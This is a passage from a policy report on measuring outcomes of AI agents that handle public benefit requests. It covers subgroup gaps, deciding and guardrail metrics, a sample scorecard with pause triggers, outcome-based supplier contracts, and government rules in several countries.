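Outcomes can improve on average while getting worse for people who find the new service hard to use. The next table splits the 2,000 people in the example comparing staff with the agent, again with invented numbers.

| Group | People in each service | Helped correctly by staff line | Helped correctly with agent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | 100 | 60 | 40 |
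| Need another language | 50 | 26 | 17 |
| Everyone else | 850 | 544 | 629 |
| Total | 1,000 | 630 | 686 |

The agent helps 85 more people than staff do in the largest group, but 29 fewer in the other two combined. If the agency sent the 150 people in those two groups straight to staff and everyone else to the agent, it would help 629 + 60 + 26 = 715 people, more than either service alone. It might help even more, since the staff line would be much less busy.

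A trial that recruits people on a website would miss those who don't use it. The agency has to assign people to the AI agent or the existing service wherever they ask for help, including by phone and at the counter, and count those who can't use what they are offered. *Directional AI Advice* found no sign that doctors changed how they treated patients who didn't have the chatbot, and warns that unequal access to AI tools may lead directly to unequal benefits.

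Small groups also need larger samples. With 50 people in each service, the 18-point gap for those who need another language has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400 in each, the margin falls to about 7. The Treasury's guidance recommends oversampling such groups, as in an audit. According to the guidance, an AI system may serve some groups worse because its training data is unrepresentative or because it is poorly accessible to disabled people, but a well-trained system could be less biased than the staff it replaces.

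The agency should choose the groups before the trial, because with 20 groups and no real differences, about one will show a "significant" result by chance. Language, disability, age and internet access are obvious choices. Older people, for example, did worse with the agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested. Reading level is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues found that the Los Angeles chatbot wrote at the level of the last three years of American high school, above the recommended eighth-grade level (about age 13). Caseworkers could simplify its answers for their clients, but someone using an agent alone would not have that help.

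## Choosing a set of metrics and keeping it reliable

An agency that links its cases, audits samples and runs a fair trial will have dozens of figures about its AI agent. If managers choose among them after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that looks good. Before launch, the agency should therefore name the figure it will use to decide whether to keep the agent, the figures that could lead it to stop the agent, and the figures that staff will use only for planning.

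### Deciding, guarding and planning

The deciding metric should be an outcome, the share of everyone who sought help whose problem was correctly resolved, compared with the same share for the staff line. Combining several metrics into one score, as England's star ratings for hospitals did, lets speed make up for mistakes. Suppose agent A scores 95 out of 100 for speed and 55 for correct resolution, and agent B scores 70 and 78. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 74, although it helps 23 fewer people in every 100.

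Correct resolution misses some problems, which guardrail metrics can catch. It counts every failure equally, whether someone got no answer or lost an appeal because the agent gave the wrong deadline, so the agency needs a separate figure for serious errors. An average can also hide poor results for one group. If the limit for a result is four weeks, a payment after two days and one after 27 days count the same, so the agency also needs a figure for time to result. People who give up already count as failures, but a separate figure lets the agency identify them weeks sooner.

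Staff and suppliers should not earn bonuses for a guardrail metric. They only have to keep it within its limit, so they have little reason to improve it further at the expense of other work. Guardrails can also protect related services. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wanted the IRS's new phone metric to reflect how staffing decisions affect paper processing and letters, since the same employees do that work and answer the phones.

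Handle time, speed of answer and containment are still useful for planning shifts, but they shouldn't be used to set bonuses or supplier payments, or to claim success. A sudden change in one of them is still worth investigating. If containment jumps from 50% to 70% in the week after a supplier updates the agent, staff should read some of that week's contained conversations to see whether people got answers or stopped trying.

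### Nine figures against four ways to fail

The next table shows whether each of nine common metrics can diverge from citizen outcomes in each of the four ways. "Yes" means the metric can improve in that way without people being helped.

| Figure | Leaving people out | Stopping the clock early | Trading care for speed | Passing the work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle time | Yes, if the average omits long calls | Yes, by ending calls early | Yes | Yes, by transferring callers |
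| Average speed of answer | Yes, by omitting callbacks and people who hang up | Yes, if a recorded message counts as an answer | Yes, rushed calls free staff to answer | Yes, by sending callers to a website |
| Containment rate | Yes, people who can't reach the agent never count | Yes, the end of the chat counts as the end of the problem | Yes, a quick wrong answer counts | Yes, by sending people to another office |
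| Closures | Yes, open cases don't count | Yes | Yes | Yes, a referral can close a case |
| Repeat contact | Yes, people who give up don't return | Yes, a short follow-up misses late returns | Partly, people return only if they notice the mistake | Yes, they may return to a different office |
| Survey score | Yes, most people don't answer | Yes, if the survey comes before the payment | Partly, people must notice the mistake | Partly, people may blame the other office |
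| Appeals | Yes, many people with a good case don't appeal | Yes, someone without a decision has nothing to appeal | Partly, only for mistakes that people contest | Yes, a referral is not a decision |
| Audited correctness | Yes, if reviewers sample only finished cases | Partly, the file may not show whether the money arrived | No, if reviewers apply the rules strictly | No, if reviewers count needless referrals as errors |
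| Linked outcome | Partly, it misses people the agency can't identify | No, it waits for the payment | Yes, a wrong payment still shows as a payment | Partly, it needs the other office's records |

The table shows what can happen but not how often. In an office where nobody gains from short calls, handle time may not be distorted at all.

Audits and linked outcomes are the most reliable measures, and each offsets the other's main weakness. If an agency uses both on a random sample of everyone who tried to get help, the main gap left is people the agency can't identify.

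### A scorecard for changes of circumstances

Suppose an AI agent handles changes of circumstances for a housing benefit, such as the cut in Ruth's hours, and the service gets 20,000 requests a month. As long as the agent runs, the system sends a random 5% of people to the staff line first, so the agency can always compare the agent's results with current results from staff. The numbers in both tables are invented. An agency would base its own on its staff line's record and how much harm mistakes do.

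| Figure and role | Definition | Denominator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct resolution (decides) | The right amount and any arrears arrive within four weeks of the first attempt, and the person doesn't have to come back | Everyone who tried to report a change, including people who hung up | Payment records, plus weekly audits of 100 random cases from each service |
| Serious errors (guardrail) | A payment wrong by £50 a month or more, a missed legal deadline, or a change to someone else's record | Every request that reached the agent | The same audits, plus a list of every record the agent changed |
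| People who gave up (guardrail) | The person left without a result and made no further contact within two weeks | Everyone who started a call or chat | Phone and chat logs, linked by case number |
| Gap between groups (guardrail) | How far correct resolution with the agent falls below the staff line's, for each group chosen before launch | Everyone in the group who tried to report a change | Extra audits of people in those groups |
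| Time to result (guardrail) | Share of cases still open eight weeks after the first attempt | Everyone who reported a change | Case and payment records |
| Handle time, speed of answer, containment (planning) | As the software reports them | All contacts | Phone and chat software |

The second table shows how soon each figure arrives, who checks it and when it stops the agent.

| Figure | Delay | Who checks it | Level that triggers a pause |
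|---|---|---|---|
| Correct resolution | Ten weeks | Auditors who don't report to the head of the service | 5 points below the staff line over three months |
| Serious errors | One week | Benefit specialists from another office | One change to the wrong person's record, or errors in 3% of a month's cases |
| People who gave up | Two weeks | The agency's statisticians | 10% in any week, or more than on the staff line |
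| Gap between groups | Ten weeks, after six months of cases | Statisticians and claimants' organisations | 7 points for any group |
| Time to result | Eight weeks | Auditors, who compare start dates with phone logs | 5% of cases |
| Planning figures | Same day | Team managers | None |

Chance alone can produce a gap of about four points between the two services over three months, so a trigger below that would often stop a good agent. A single change to the wrong person's record is enough to justify a pause because software that makes this mistake once will probably make it again.

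The person who can order a pause should not have goals that depend on the agent. In Philadelphia, managers knew that the VA official's approval rate was impossible, but they needed the completed claims.

Pausing the agent also does harm if the staff line can't cope with the extra calls, so the agency could pause only one type of request, such as changes in earnings, or go back to an earlier version. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers how federal agencies buy AI, encourages agencies to make suppliers restore the previous version when a new one misses the agreed standard. It also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them retire a system.

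### Definitions, checks and samples

For each figure, the agency should publish when timing starts and stops, who is in the denominator, and how the figure has changed over time. When the IRS replaced its phone measure, Johnson and Holtzblatt argued that the new measures would be informative only if the IRS explained how it computed them. They also asked for comparable estimates of past performance, without which nobody could judge whether service had improved.

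Suppose a benefits office reports a correct resolution rate of 64% and then starts counting people who hang up, which lowers the rate to 58%. Readers who see only the new figure will think the service has got worse. If a later manager quietly stops counting those people, the service will seem to improve by six points. Publishing both versions for a year prevents both mistakes.

The agency should announce a change of metric, with the reason and the likely effect, before anyone has seen results under the new definition. It should also avoid changes in the months before a target is due. The Social Security Administration added and removed phone measures on its website as its leadership changed.

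Checks have to continue after launch. GAO, which reviewed federal AI purchases in 2026, reported that concerns about buying AI include the difficulty of monitoring performance and the risk that models get worse over time. An outside auditor can repeat a few dozen of the agency's own audits each year to see whether the agency's reviewers have become lenient. The auditor should also look for results that cluster just inside a limit, such as a serious-error rate of 2.9% month after month when the trigger is 3%.

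Samples should be unpredictable. If staff draw the sample after the cases have ended, nobody can take extra care over the ones reviewers will read. The agency can also change which risky cases it oversamples each month without announcing the change.

Suppliers can also tune an agent on the test cases. OMB therefore tells agencies to use their own data for independent evaluations, keep it from the supplier, and make it as similar as possible to real use. But a supplier that never sees its agent's mistakes can't fix them. One compromise is to show the supplier half of the errors that reviewers find and withhold the other half. If the agent improves only on the kinds of case the supplier has seen, the agency will know the fix was narrow.

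### Paying suppliers for confirmed results

An agency could pay its supplier for results that audits confirm, rather than for conversations that end. OMB encourages performance-based contracts, but says agencies considering incentives must think carefully about whether the metrics are tied to the outcomes they want and whether they can measure a baseline. The supplier must also give the agency the access and time it needs to run its own tests.

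Suppose the supplier earns £1.50 for each correct resolution and nothing for anything else. It then pays to have the agent guess, because a wrong answer costs the supplier nothing and passing the person to staff earns nothing. Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right, r the payment for a right answer, d the deduction for a wrong one and m the payment for a prompt transfer to staff. Answering pays the supplier better than transferring when

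pr − (1 − p)d > m, or p > (m + d)/(r + d).

If m and d are both zero, answering pays more than transferring at any chance of being right. If the agency pays 50p for a transfer and wants the agent to answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, the deduction has to be £3.50, because (0.5 + 3.5)/(1.5 + 3.5) = 0.8.

The agency can't audit every request, so it applies the shares in its random sample to the whole month. If the sample shows 68% right, 12% wrong and 20% transferred, the payment for 10,000 requests is £10,200 − £4,200 + £1,000 = £7,000. If the sample happens to include three more wrong cases and three fewer right ones in every 100, the payment falls to £5,500. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a weaker reward when measurement is noisier, so a contract like this should probably be mostly a fixed fee, with a smaller payment for results.

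A supplier can game confirmed results too. Its agent might discourage people with complicated cases before the system counts them, or transfer every hard case to collect the 50p fee. Setting a separate price for each type of request and counting everyone who starts a chat limits both. The supplier might also split one request into three, so the contract should pay only once for each change a person requests. Because the supplier might press for a lenient definition of an error, the agency should set the definition in the contract and have an independent arbiter apply it.

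Even an honest supplier paid for each resolution has little reason to report that a letter is confusing, because it loses income when the agency rewrites the letter and fewer people need to ask about it. The agency therefore has to look for failure demand itself.

### The case against outcome metrics

One serious argument for managing by operational metrics instead is that outcomes arrive late. The Swiss software for placing refugees, for example, seemed to make almost no difference for a year. If a supplier updates its agent every month and results take ten weeks, each result comes from a version the supplier has already replaced twice.

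Outcomes also depend on things the agency doesn't control. A claimant's payment may be wrong because an employer sent the wrong payslip, and an office in a poor area may get harder cases than one in a rich area. When an agency launches a chatbot and redesigns its website at about the same time, it can't easily tell which change affected outcomes. Measuring outcomes also costs money and takes skilled staff away from claims, so people wait longer. Outcome figures are also less useful for daily decisions, because a team leader can act on a queue of 90 callers but not on a report that 64% of January's cases ended correctly.

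Some of the best evidence on targets comes from England's four-hour limit on time spent in A&E. Staff could act on it the same evening, and it probably saved lives even though hospitals gamed it. A manager could reasonably conclude that a well-chosen time limit does more good than an accurate figure that arrives too late to use.

The agency's choice of outcome largely determines how long it must wait for results. It may take a year to learn whether Ruth kept her home, which depends on much besides her benefit. The agency can learn within four weeks whether she received £620 in that time, which depends mostly on its own work. Weekly audits can catch a common fault in a new version within days. The agency can also log which version handled each case, try new versions on old cases with known answers, and release them to a tenth of users first. The Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation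 of AI Interventions* recommends rapid checks during the roll-out and regular evaluations of longer-term outcomes afterwards.

Random assignment solves most of the attribution problem. Employers' wrong payslips and the new website affect both groups, so the difference between the groups still shows the agent's effect. Random assignment does not make offices in different areas comparable, so outcome figures are a poor basis for ranking offices. They are even worse for rewarding individual caseworkers, who each handle too few cases for a reliable result.

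The scorecard's main audits cover about 800 cases a month. At half an hour each and £30 an hour, they cost £12,000 a month, or 60p for each of the 20,000 requests. A council with 500 requests a month would pay £24 per request for the same precision, which is too much. Small councils that use the same agent could share auditors or accept wider margins of error. For simple questions, such as when an office opens, checking a few answers a month is enough.

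The objection about daily management is right, so services should keep operational metrics for planning. The A&E evidence also supports a time limit where delay itself does harm, so the scorecard includes time to result. But hospitals' waiting figures alone could not show whether fewer A&E patients died, or that eye patients in Bristol were losing their sight.

No trial seems to have compared agencies that manage by outcomes with agencies that manage by operational metrics, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

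### What official rules require

Central government rules in the US, Canada, Australia and the UK direct agencies to measure their services or their AI systems, but do not require them to measure whether cases are resolved correctly.

OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025) applies to federal bodies whose services reach many people or affect them strongly. For each priority service they choose, they must survey customers after a transaction and send OMB the results every quarter for publication. OMB defines customer experience as the public's perceptions and overall satisfaction. Under the guidance, a body that runs only one survey should place it at or near the end of the service, where people who gave up earlier may never see it. GAO's *Federal Customer Experience* (2025) found that OMB's goals for improving customer service were not specific enough to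 measure progress.

The US rules for AI go further. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. OMB presumes that this includes deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for such systems or stop using them:

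- tests before launch that reflect expected real-world outcomes
- an impact assessment, which a reviewer who did not help develop the system has to check
- continued monitoring for harm
- human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate

Agencies must also have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' AI memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

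These practices would fit the scorecard well, but an agency can comply without using it. The agency may support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and the metrics can concern cost or customer experience. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. An AI agent that only explains the rules may also fall outside the definition, because no official decision is based on its answer, even though people may never apply if it wrongly tells them they don't qualify.

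Canada comes closer to requiring an outcome measure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions about people, including benefit decisions. Departments must monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule and publish how effectively it meets the programme's objectives. For a housing benefit, those objectives would presumably include paying the right amount. But the directive does not specify how to measure effectiveness. In September 2025, the Canadian government wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, on GCcollab, still listed guidance on this requirement as "upcoming".

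Australia has chosen a simpler measure, which is how well agencies help users finish the tasks they start. *The criteria* sets this as the minimum that agencies should monitor. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Meeting the Digital Performance Standard*, new or redeveloped public-facing digital services must measure their effectiveness if they come under Australia's investment oversight rules and received funding in the 2025-26 budget or later. Monitoring task completion reveals users who give up partway, whom a satisfaction survey can miss, but a user who finishes a form and gets the wrong payment still counts as a success. Agencies assess themselves, and *Measuring success of the Digital Performance Standard* explains that the data are not meant for comparing services.

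The UK relies more on advice, and its central guide to evaluation is HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*. According to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the new edition adds an annex on "Test and Learn", in which teams use social research to keep adjusting a service before a full impact assessment. It also expands its advice on social costs and benefits that evaluators can't express in money, which would include much of the harm from a wrong answer.

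The Treasury's separate guidance on AI shows both approaches in its invented examples. For an AI system that warns doctors when patients with chronic lung disease are getting worse, the evaluators count flare-ups and hospital admissions, which are outcomes. For the government chatbot, they list the number of user issues resolved among the expected results but never report it. They base their main findings on satisfaction and calls to the help centre.
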